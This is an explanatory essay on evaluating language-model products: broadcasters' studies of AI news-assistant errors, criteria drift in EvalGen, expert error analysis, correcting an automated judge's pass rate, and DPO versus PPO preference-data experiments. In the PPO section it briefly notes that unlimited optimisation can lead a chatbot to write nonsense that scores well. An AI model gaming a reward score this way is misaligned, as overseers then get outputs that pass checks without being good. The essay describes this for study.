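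Hiding the names did not remove the broadcasters' own interest in the results. According to the BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, people who see errors in AI summaries blame news providers as well as AI developers. Broadcasters also want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

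To guard against unfair marking, the broadcasters gave reviewers written and video briefings with examples of minor and significant issues, and project teams then checked that clear evidence supported each significant issue. The EBU and BBC don't describe an equally thorough search for issues that reviewers missed, so the check may have made the published issue rates too low.

The study had no human-written answers for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the 45% reflects strict marking. When METR included already merged human work in its study of code, maintainers rejected about a third of it. Journalists might likewise find significant issues in some of their colleagues' summaries if they didn't know who had written them.

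The evidence is weakest on whether reviewers agreed with each other. The BBC reported "moderate agreement" from a small test in its first study but gave no figure, and the October report gives no measure of agreement. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers, so chance alone would have put nearly all the rates between about 36% and 54%. The EBU and BBC think assistants may be worse in some languages and some newsrooms may be stricter, and they warn against comparing countries. The BBC, CBC, Germany's Deutsche Welle and America's NPR all worked in English, so they could have checked for differences in strictness by rating the same 40 answers.

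### Pressure on developers and regulators

In February 2025 the BBC asked AI companies to explain how they would fix the problems. It also wanted them to work with broadcasters, the government and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, on effective regulation. It suggested that a regulator or research institute should run regular tests.

In January, before the BBC published its study, Apple paused its AI news summaries after they had produced several inaccurate headlines. The Star's *AI chatbots unable to accurately summarise news, BBC study finds* (2025) quotes Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, praising the decision and asking other companies to listen as Apple had. A few embarrassing headlines seem to have been enough to prompt the pause, without any written criteria or error rates.

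The October report said more bluntly that developers had not made these errors a priority. It asked them to publish their own results regularly for each language and market, and to give publishers more control over their content. The broadcasters preferred industry-led solutions but also wanted policymakers to step in. The EBU pressed European and national regulators to enforce existing laws. Neither study includes a reply from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Perplexity. By contrast, three developers cooperated with Transluce when it tested their chatbots on mental health.

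The EBU was still asking for "enforceable accountability" in July 2026, at an event alongside a United Nations meeting in Geneva. It supported the request with the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Broadcasters can also punish a company directly by blocking its assistant from their websites. This protects their articles from misuse but probably doesn't improve the answers people receive, because a blocked assistant will usually still answer the question, perhaps from worse sources. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions were Wikipedia pages, and the EBU and BBC think the lawsuit may be part of the reason.

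### Whether the answers improved

The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC's own ratings. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. The fall is probably too large to be chance, but the rounds differed. The first used paid versions of at least three of the assistants, while the second used free ones. The broadcasters also had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants often get wrong.

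The toolkit can't have caused the improvement, because the broadcasters published it after collecting both sets of answers. The February study might have helped. It had criticised missing links, and the number of BBC answers without a link fell from 25 to 1. However, all four companies received the same criticism, and only two improved on accuracy. The share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, and Copilot's share also fell, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement. Google had released a new Gemini model between the two rounds, which could explain much of the change even if the BBC had no influence.

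Developers have since replaced the models, and ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5 by mid-October 2025. The broadcasters do not appear to have published a repeat in 2026, but others have run different tests. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions over two weeks in February, based on same-day BBC reporting.

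In August, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The EBU and BBC had left Google's summaries out of their study because Google often didn't show one for news questions.

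The NPR result is encouraging, but rejecting a known falsehood is a different task from quoting a union leader correctly. The broadcasters would need to repeat their own test to find out whether answers have improved on their criteria, preferably mixing in some of the 2025 answers to check whether reviewers had become stricter or more lenient. Even then, any improvement might come from better models rather than the broadcasters' toolkit. The broadcasters could also track a few kinds of failure without publishing them. If the published kinds became rarer much faster than the unpublished ones, that would be some evidence that the toolkit had helped.

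## How product teams turn reviewed outputs into release checks

A team that builds its own product on a language model can change the product and refuse to release a version that falls short, whereas the public broadcasters could only criticise AI companies' assistants. Few such teams can afford 262 physicians or 2,000 hours of expert comparisons, so many write a few criteria and have an automated judge apply them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that helps developers check whether such a judge agrees with them. In a trial of the tool, the developers kept changing their minds about what a good output was.

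### Criteria that change during grading

The EvalGen tool starts from the prompt, the written instructions a developer has given the model. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes pass/fail criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks, either as Python code or as instructions to an automated judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. It reports the share of bad outputs the checks catch and the share of good outputs they wrongly fail.

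The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 outputs extracting information from doctor-patient calls, each tool caught only a third of the bad ones. The bad outputs often revealed personal details, so a hospital could not have relied on either tool to protect patients' privacy.

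Nine practitioners who had built products on language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. They had to check a model that extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities.

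People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant in their study said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags, and EvalGen generated the same check for two of them, code that looked for the hash character. This worked for the participant who wanted the model to turn #Nike into Nike, but could not work for the one who wanted the model to ignore #Nike altogether and had never written that down. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the match between the checks and their grades an average of 3.8.

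The study's nine volunteers, who had answered a Twitter post about this problem, were a small and unusual sample. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the volunteers' criteria would have settled if they had had longer than 40 minutes, because the volunteers were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different ones. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep forcing judges to refine a legal standard.

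An organisation should therefore treat any standard it wrote before reading outputs as a draft. Adding a criterion for an unforeseen fault is safer than relaxing an existing one, because the addition makes the standard more complete, while changing "all" to "most" can make the model look better without improving it. If the pharmacy chain's chatbot regularly left out the risk of bleeding, a tired pharmacist might start to accept answers without it. The chain could require a written reason for relaxing a criterion, one that would convince a pharmacist who had never seen the chatbot's answers.

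The team would also need to regrade old outputs under the new wording. One EvalGen participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those labels reflect a standard the participant no longer held, even though they look reliable.

### Reading outputs before writing rules

Shreya Shankar, who led the EvalGen study, teaches evaluation with the consultant Hamel Husain. More than 5,000 engineers and product managers have taken their course, and *AI Evals*, on hamel.dev, collects their answers to common questions. They call error analysis the central activity in evaluation.

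A team gathers about 100 varied records of people using the product. Someone who knows the field reads at least 30 without help from AI and writes a free-form note about anything that went wrong from the user's point of view, even if the model wasn't at fault. She doesn't try to explain the cause yet. She works without a detailed rubric, because reviewers ticking off items can overlook problems that no item covers. Then she groups similar notes and counts each group. An AI agent can suggest groups and look for similar failures in the remaining records, but she accepts or rejects each suggestion. She keeps reviewing records until she stops finding new kinds of failure.

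The chief pharmacist's list might look like this:

| Failure | Conversations out of 100 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask which other medicines the customer takes | 14 | Add this to the prompt and count again |
| Links to a page that no longer exists | 9 | Fix the links and have code test them |
| Frightens the customer unnecessarily | 5 | Rewrite the prompt, then build an automated judge if the problem persists |
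| Permits ibuprofen with warfarin | 2 | Fix it before anything else and add more test questions |

The counts help set priorities, but here the rarest failure is the most dangerous. A random sample can also miss rare failures. If a failure affects 1% of conversations, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 100 will contain no examples of it. Husain and Shankar recommend searching for rare failures directly, for example among unusually long conversations, while keeping some randomly chosen conversations in every batch. The random ones are needed to estimate how common each failure is.

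Once the groups are clear, the expert marks each output pass or fail and notes why. Husain and Shankar prefer this to a 1-to-5 scale because reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose the middle score to avoid a hard decision. In the study of therapy notes, therapists also agreed much more on yes/no criteria than on scales. To measure partial progress, a team can split a criterion into several, such as one for each of five facts an answer should include.

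Husain and Shankar would automate only some of these checks. Many failures occur because nobody told the model what to do, and a better prompt fixes them. A check written in code takes few resources to run and is worth keeping. An automated judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so Husain and Shankar reserve it for persistent failures that the team will work on repeatedly.

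They spent 60% to 80% of the development time on their own projects doing error analysis and evaluation, and they advise teams not to switch models unless error analysis suggests the model is the problem. Their advice draws on experience, but they sell a course in the method and don't compare it with spending the same time on something else.

### One expert with the final say

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar recommend a "benevolent dictator", a single expert in the field who decides what counts as good. Others can advise, but engineers don't have to wait for five specialists to agree before fixing something. If a product needs five specialists to judge one conversation, Husain and Shankar suspect it is trying to do too much.

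The main argument against relying on one expert is that nobody can separate her knowledge from her habits. With only one labeller, a company cannot measure inter-rater agreement. If engineers tune an automated judge to her labels, it will learn her blind spots too, and will still score well when they test it against more of her labels. The disagreements among METR's maintainers and among mental health experts suggest that the choice of expert can matter a great deal.

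*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well one expert's preferences predict another's in a field with few settled standards. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The paper tested whether a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same research question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

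Before the discussions, the preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards they matched 49% of the time, so discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement rose only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. If a company had appointed one of the ten as its sole judge of proposals, the resulting standard would mostly have reflected that person's own preferences.

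A company that leaves the final decision to one expert can check some of her habits by having a second expert label about 50 of the same outputs without seeing her verdicts. When their labels differ, Husain and Shankar advise the two experts to find the part of the rubric that caused the disagreement, add a rule or an example to settle it, and relabel the affected outputs. If they still disagree, the expert in charge decides and records her reason.

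### Who should write the criteria

The expert in charge doesn't have to write every criterion. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria from experts, lay users and language models. Experts wrote fact-based criteria that had long-term value. Lay users cared more about whether an answer was easy to use, and models wrote procedural checks for the immediate task. The paper also reported criteria drift, as the criteria became more alike at the later stage.

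For the warfarin question, a pharmacist might write the check "limits paracetamol to four tablets a day". A customer might write "tells me in the first sentence whether I can take ibuprofen", which the pharmacist may not have thought of. A model might write "mentions both medicines named in the question", which is reasonable, but a dangerous answer could easily pass it.

Models are useful for a first draft of the criteria. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions reflected what they wanted, and one said they cured writer's block. But another got suggestions such as response time, which nobody can judge by reading an output.

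The evidence on model-written criteria is less favourable in specialist fields. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), a model wrote criteria for medical questions from HealthBench, but they matched the physicians' criteria poorly. The match improved when the model first saw physicians' criteria for similar questions, so a company that has some expert criteria can use them to get better drafts of new ones.

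Dhole and Agichtein also found that automated judges were better at choosing a physician's answer over a bad one when they used criteria written for the specific question. With general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, both answers often passed. The test probably exaggerates the benefit, because a model wrote the bad answers to meet criteria for unrelated questions, which made them easy to catch with criteria about the actual question.

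*Learning to judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested whether models could both write criteria and apply them, using a method called GER-Eval. The models wrote sensible criteria for each task and applied them fairly consistently, but their scoring became less reliable on tasks that depended on facts or specialist knowledge. Hospitals and law firms most need standards for those tasks. They could let a model draft the criteria and ask users what is missing, but an expert should approve every criterion that depends on a fact.

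### Correcting an automated judge's score

Once the criteria are ready, an automated judge can apply them to far more outputs than an expert could read. Husain and Shankar recommend building a separate judge for each type of failure, and having a trusted expert label 100 to 200 outputs as pass or fail for each one. Between 10% and 20% of these outputs can serve as examples in the judge's instructions. Engineers use another 40% to 45% to find and correct the judge's mistakes. They keep the rest for a final test, since a judge adjusted many times to fit one set of labels may do worse on others.

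The final test should measure separately how many good outputs the judge passes and how many bad ones it fails. When nearly all the outputs are good, overall agreement can be misleading, as it can with human raters.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's judge passes 95% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. The chain will release a new version only if at least 78% of its answers are good, and the judge passes 80%. The version seems to qualify. But the judge also passes 30% of bad answers, so if *q* is the true share of good answers:

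observed pass rate = 0.95*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*)

Solving this for *q* gives a formula that works for any judge:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + share of bad outputs failed − 1) / (share of good outputs passed + share of bad outputs failed − 1)

For the new version, this is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or 76.9%. The version misses the 78% threshold, and the chain should hold it back. The numbers for 1,000 answers show why:

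| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 731 | 38 | 769 |
| Bad answers | 69 | 162 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge passed 69 bad answers and failed only 38 good ones, so its pass rate was too high. With a better chatbot, its pass rate could be too low, because there would be fewer bad answers for it to pass by mistake. For example, an observed pass rate of 90% would correspond to a true rate of 92.3%.

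The judge's error rates are estimates. If the 70% came from a test on 50 bad answers, the true figure could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%. The corrected pass rate would then lie between roughly 71% and 80%, a range that includes the threshold. Holding the version back is still sensible, but the chain can't be confident that the version is below standard until pharmacists label more answers.

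The formula also assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new version as it did in the test. This may not hold, since GDPval's automated grader agreed less well with experts about OpenAI's stronger models. The chain should therefore have a pharmacist label a small sample from each new version. If the criterion is blocking, she would also need to read many of the answers the judge passed, because the formula estimates how many bad answers got through, but not which ones.

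### When the judge cannot match the experts

Validation sometimes shows that a judge is not worth using. Baig and colleagues built a test from 92 pairs of proposals that their researchers had already scored. For each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart out of five and was strongly confident after discussion. They estimated that other experienced researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

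Baig and colleagues identified two causes of the models' poor results. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, against the rubric's instructions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences gave mixed results, and some models just noted which techniques a particular researcher liked.

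The experts' labels have weaknesses too. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that people or models could form a considered opinion with so few resources. If the labels partly record first impressions, a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right.

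The correction formula is unreliable for judges as weak as those in TASTE. If a judge passes 60% of good outputs and fails 60% of bad ones, the formula divides by 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. An organisation with such a judge should leave the decision to people and perhaps give them more than ten minutes to make it.

### From test results to a release decision

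A reliable score protects nobody unless the team acts on it. Husain and Shankar use some checks before release and others on live traffic. Following their advice, the pharmacy chain might set up this schedule:

| When | What the team checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| After every change to the product | At least 100 saved questions, mostly with code | The engineer corrects the change |
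| Before a release | The trusted evaluation set, with validated judges and a pharmacist | The head of the product holds the version back |
| Before a customer sees an answer | A few fast rules, such as a maximum dose | The chatbot rewrites the answer or declines to give it |
| Every week | 10 to 20 unusual live conversations | The chief pharmacist adds new failures to the saved questions |
| Every two to four weeks | At least 100 recent conversations | The team repeats its error analysis |

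The saved questions work as regression tests, which detect old faults that have come back. Before relying on a new check, the team should try to get a bad answer past it, as FrontierCode does with bad code.

To set a release threshold, Husain and Shankar suggest measuring the share of outputs that pass every check. They would calculate this share separately for failures that should block a release and for those the company can tolerate. The share falls quickly as a team adds checks. If outputs pass each of 20 independent checks 99% of the time, only 82% pass them all, so a lower share after adding checks doesn't necessarily mean the product has got worse.

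Husain and Shankar also warn that a 100% pass rate probably means the tests are too easy, and that a 70% pass rate might be more informative. This makes sense for tests that guide development, but a version should have to pass every test of a blocking criterion before release. The pharmacy chain should keep looking for harder questions about ibuprofen, and still refuse to release any version that fails one.

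The team chose its saved questions for their difficulty, so it needs a random sample of live conversations to estimate how often customers receive bad answers. If 6 out of 100 sampled conversations contain a failure, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. Husain and Shankar therefore track confidence intervals and investigate when the whole interval is on the wrong side of the threshold. For a dangerous failure, such as an answer permitting ibuprofen, the chain should investigate after a single live case.

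Every check also needs an owner who can change or retire it. "How do I maintain my evals over time," an EvalGen participant asked, wondering whether to repeat the whole process. The owner can start by recording versions. Husain and Shankar store prompts in Git, which logs each change to a file and who made it. The chain could do the same for its guidelines, rubrics, judges and evaluation set. If the pass rate rises from 84% to 88%, the team can look up whether the chatbot, the judge or the rubric changed. If several changed at once, it can run the old chatbot under the new rubric to see how much of the rise came from an easier standard.

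A new model needs a full round of checks, even if it leads the public rankings. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of general capabilities.

### Outside testers in Singapore

Husain and Shankar think outsourcing error analysis is usually a big mistake, because outsiders lack unspoken knowledge of the product and its users, and the team doesn't learn from reading the failures itself. Singapore has tried giving outsiders a larger role. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to IMDA, the pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations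 that had deployed generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation reports that the participants came from ten industries.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the pilot's rules. Each application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and a firm that had neither built nor deployed it had to test it. The testers had to examine the whole application as well as the model. The foundation gives two reasons why a real application needs a stricter standard than a general-purpose model. A healthcare service can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk, and an application connects the model to other data and systems that can also fail. The pharmacy chain's model might work perfectly and still give a wrong dose if the chain's medicines database is out of date.

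The organisers reported in May 2025 that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. Models have improved a great deal since then, but results from TASTE and Epoch suggest that experts are still needed for work that is hard to verify. The pilot also led to a voluntary starter kit for businesses and, from July 2025, a continuing programme that matches companies with testers, described in OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

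Outside testing can fit with Husain and Shankar's advice. A company's own expert can read the failures and define a good answer, while an outside firm, which has less reason to worry about the launch date, looks for faults she has missed. The company would still have to set up enforcement itself. The pilot covered technical testing but not compliance with internal processes, so a company could take part without showing that anyone had the authority to stop a release.

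## Experiments on preference data and training methods

Researchers who train models on preference data have compared where effort is best spent, which Husain and Shankar didn't do for error analysis. Many conclude that the data matters more than the training method. Nathan Lambert calls preference data "the engine of preference fine-tuning" in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in the title of their comparison of datasets, *When Data Is the Algorithm*.

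People who say this may mean that better data improves a model more than a better algorithm does, which experiments can test. They may also mean that an organisation needs a clear standard before it can benefit from either, because labellers who don't know what to look for produce labels of little use to any algorithm. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, asks how anyone can improve models on capabilities "we don't really know how to score". Or they may mean that without a trusted evaluation nobody can tell which dataset or algorithm did better. An organisation could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

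### PPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. In the last step of reward-model training, it adjusts the chatbot so that answers with high reward scores become more likely. It also penalises the chatbot for drifting away from the version it started as, because unlimited optimisation for the score can lead the chatbot to write nonsense that scores well. PPO therefore maximises the average reward score minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The process is slow and expensive because the chatbot has to keep writing new answers and the engineers have to run several large models at the same time.

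Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, needs no reward model and no new answers. It trains the chatbot on the recorded pairs, making each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Here π(A) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer A, π₀(A) is the same probability before training, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO replaces the reward score in that formula with β log[π(A)/π₀(A)]. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes A 150 times as likely as before and B 150 times less likely. The difference in brackets is then about 1, the predicted chance rises to 0.73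 and the loss falls to 0.31. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce changes of that size, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of words.

### What wrong labels do to both algorithms

PPO's reward model and DPO both fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the recorded choices, so wrong records mislead both. Suppose 90% of careful pharmacists would prefer answer A to answer B, but carelessness flips 20% of the labels at random. The share of records in which A wins is then:

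0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference rate *p* implies a reward gap of log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The gap between A and B therefore falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The same calculation for other pairs shows which ones lose the most:

| True preference rate | Recorded rate | True reward gap | Recorded reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
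| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

With correct labels, the gap for a mistake that nearly every pharmacist would reject is about twice the gap for a lesser fault, but with the flipped labels it is only slightly larger. The chatbot then learns that permitting ibuprofen is bad, but not that it is much worse than giving a clumsy answer.

Collecting more labels of the same quality would only measure the 0.74 more precisely. An engineer who knew the flip rate could correct for it, as the pharmacy chain corrected its automated judge's pass rate, but she would need trusted labels to estimate that rate. Correcting for random flips also doesn't remove a bias that labellers share. If most of them prefer the longer answer when the shorter one is right, the recorded gap favours the wrong answer.

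An error rate of 20% may be realistic. Djuhera and colleagues used an independent reward model to check the choices in five public datasets. In four of them, the model's choices matched only 70% to 80% of the recorded ones. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes, and others involve nearly identical answers or people without a stable preference. The match was closer for the fifth dataset, which contains computer code, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to spot.

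### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

Ivison, Wang and colleagues compared preference data and training algorithms in one set of experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model that is now long out of date. They trained a copy on each of 14 preference datasets with DPO, then tested the copies on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

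Before preference training, Tülu 2 averaged 56.8 points. The best dataset raised this to 61.0 and the worst lowered it to 51.5. In their summary, Ivison and colleagues say good data improves instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, but their detailed results for the best dataset show gains of 8.6 and 12.7 points. Factual knowledge hardly changed with any dataset, so a hospital shouldn't expect preference data to teach a model new medical knowledge. The worst results came from training on data from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots' answers. Its 2024 data cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers often preferred toxic answers.

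The best dataset was a version of UltraFeedback, in which language models wrote the answers and GPT-4 scored them separately on several qualities. Choosing the better answer by the average of those scores gave 61.0 points, compared with 60.3 when the researchers used GPT-4's single overall score. Human labels also seemed to benefit from separate scores. HelpSteer, which has about 9,000 pairs scored on each quality, did as well as a dataset of almost 160,000 pairs labelled only with which answer was better overall. The UltraFeedback comparison is better evidence because HelpSteer differs from the larger dataset in other ways, but the gain with UltraFeedback was small.

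To compare algorithms, Ivison and colleagues trained models with both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to the same size:

| Dataset | Who or what judged the answers | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Users voting on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Human labellers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
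| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, with separate scores | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher in every comparison, but by only 0.7 points on average and 1.2 at most. In mathematics its lead was as much as 2.5%. The choice of dataset changed scores by 6.3 points with either algorithm. Ivison and colleagues therefore ranked data first in importance, followed by the algorithm, the quality of the reward model and the choice of questions for PPO training.

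### Later experiments on data

Three later projects looked more closely at the data and kept the training method simple. Djuhera and colleagues trained two models on each of five datasets with identical DPO settings. One of the models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, averaged 50.1 points before DPO and between 50.2 and 54.0 afterwards, depending on the dataset. The researchers then removed noisy and redundant pairs and combined the rest into a new dataset, UltraMix. It was 30% smaller than the best of the five, but models trained on it scored higher on key benchmarks.

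Their results also show that training a model on one field's data can make it worse in another. Training Llama on the code dataset raised its score on a programming test from 57.9% to 70.7%, the largest gain from any of the five datasets. But its score on a science reasoning test fell from 55.0% to 45.1%. A version of the Chinese model Qwen gained almost as much in programming without that loss. An organisation that trains a model on its own field's data should therefore check whether the model's performance on other tasks has changed.

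In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved the parts of a dataset one at a time. Simpler scoring of the answers added 1.8 points on average, better selection of questions added 1.1 and better selection of answer pairs added 2.5, for a total gain of 5.3. The best pairs were two good answers with a moderate difference between them.

The scoring result from He and colleagues, who had a language model judge answers in six ways, seems to contradict the advantage that Ivison and colleagues found for separate scores. The simplest way, giving one answer an overall score without guidelines, led to a final average of 43.5. The most elaborate, in which the judge compared two answers using detailed guidelines and explained its scores, led to 40.3. Most of that difference came from judging two answers together, which lowered the average by 2.0 points even without guidelines. Detailed guidelines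 lowered it by another 0.9 compared with brief ones. The researchers didn't test guidelines with single answers, and language models had written the detailed guidelines, so the result is little evidence about criteria that experts write for other experts.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Human annotators checked a small part of the data under a strict written protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the human decisions as examples. The training used only the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective. One resulting model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 75.2 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for an earlier model with 70 billion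 parameters.

Newer starting models may account for part of that success. Liu and colleagues also compared an older reward model with several variants in which its developers had changed the training formula. All the variants did worse on average than the original, though Liu and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other models.

These projects strengthen the case that careful data selection helps. They offer less support for the claim that it helps more than a better algorithm, because Djuhera, He and their colleagues used DPO throughout. None of the projects tested whether a clear standard has to come first. A company could test this by having two similar groups of experts label the same answers, one with guidelines and one without, and training models on each set of labels with both DPO and PPO. Other experts could then compare the four models without knowing how the company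 had trained them.

### Correct choices or better answers

An organisation with a limited budget can pay experts to check which answer in each pair is better, or to write better answers. Research seems to give conflicting advice. Ivison and colleagues concluded that correctly identifying the better answer in each pair matters more than the quality of the answers, while Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, concluded that the quality of the preferred answer matters most.

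Ivison and colleagues divided the models that had written UltraFeedback's answers into strong, middling and weak groups. For each group, they built a dataset of 10,000 questions with that group's answers, always treating the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one. Training on the strong group's answers gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middling group and 57.5 for the weak group. Since answers from stronger models hadn't produced a better model, the researchers inferred that most of the benefit came from GPT-4's choices between the answers.

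Pan and colleagues gave each question five answers, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They then changed the preferred and rejected answers separately. These are the results with UltraFeedback questions on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an automated judge compares the model's answers with another model's:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
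| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the preferred answer from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer made a difference of at most 2.9 points. In a separate experiment, widening the quality gap by choosing worse rejected answers for the same preferred ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

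Pan and colleagues also derived the model that DPO would produce under ideal conditions:

new probability ∝ old probability × (frequency among preferred answers / frequency among rejected answers)^(1/β)

DPO makes an answer more likely if it is more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. In this idealised account, DPO has no direct effect on an answer that appears in neither group. If no pair in the pharmacy chain's data contains a good explanation of the paracetamol limit, DPO cannot directly encourage one.

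Pan and colleagues replaced one answer in a pair at a time, while Ivison and colleagues replaced both. The strong models were also fairly similar in quality, with average scores from 4.12 to 4.50, while the weak ones ranged from 2.57 to 3.44. Pairs of answers from strong models may therefore have offered better examples but less contrast, and these effects could have cancelled out.

The choice of tests also explains some of the conflict. The change that added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 added only 1.1 on a mathematics test, and Ivison and colleagues averaged over many tests. But this can't explain all of it, because their three groups also differed by only two points in instruction following, the category that includes AlpacaEval.

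More importantly, neither team deliberately reversed any choices. In Pan and colleagues' data, the preferred answer always had the higher score from the reward model, so their results show what helps when the choices are assumed to be correct. If a labeller wrongly prefers the answer that recommends ibuprofen with food, rewriting that answer more clearly will make the chatbot more persuasive but no safer.

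A correct choice between two answers can be useful even when both are poor. In an example from *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), DPO on pairs of weak answers raised a model's score on school mathematics from 76.0% to 81.5%. The model presumably learned from the difference between the answers, not by copying the better one. It therefore makes sense for an organisation with a limited budget to check the choices first and then pay experts to improve the preferred answers. The rejected answers don't need improving as long as they are clearly worse.

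### The case for the training method

The size of a data effect depends on which datasets researchers include. Ivison and colleagues' 6.3-point difference is the gap between the best and worst of five datasets, and most companies would avoid the worst one for safety reasons. Choosing the better of Nectar and HH-RLHF would have gained 0.6 points under DPO, slightly less than PPO's average advantage over DPO. The study also compared only two algorithms, so it had less chance of finding a very good or very bad algorithm than a very good or very bad dataset.

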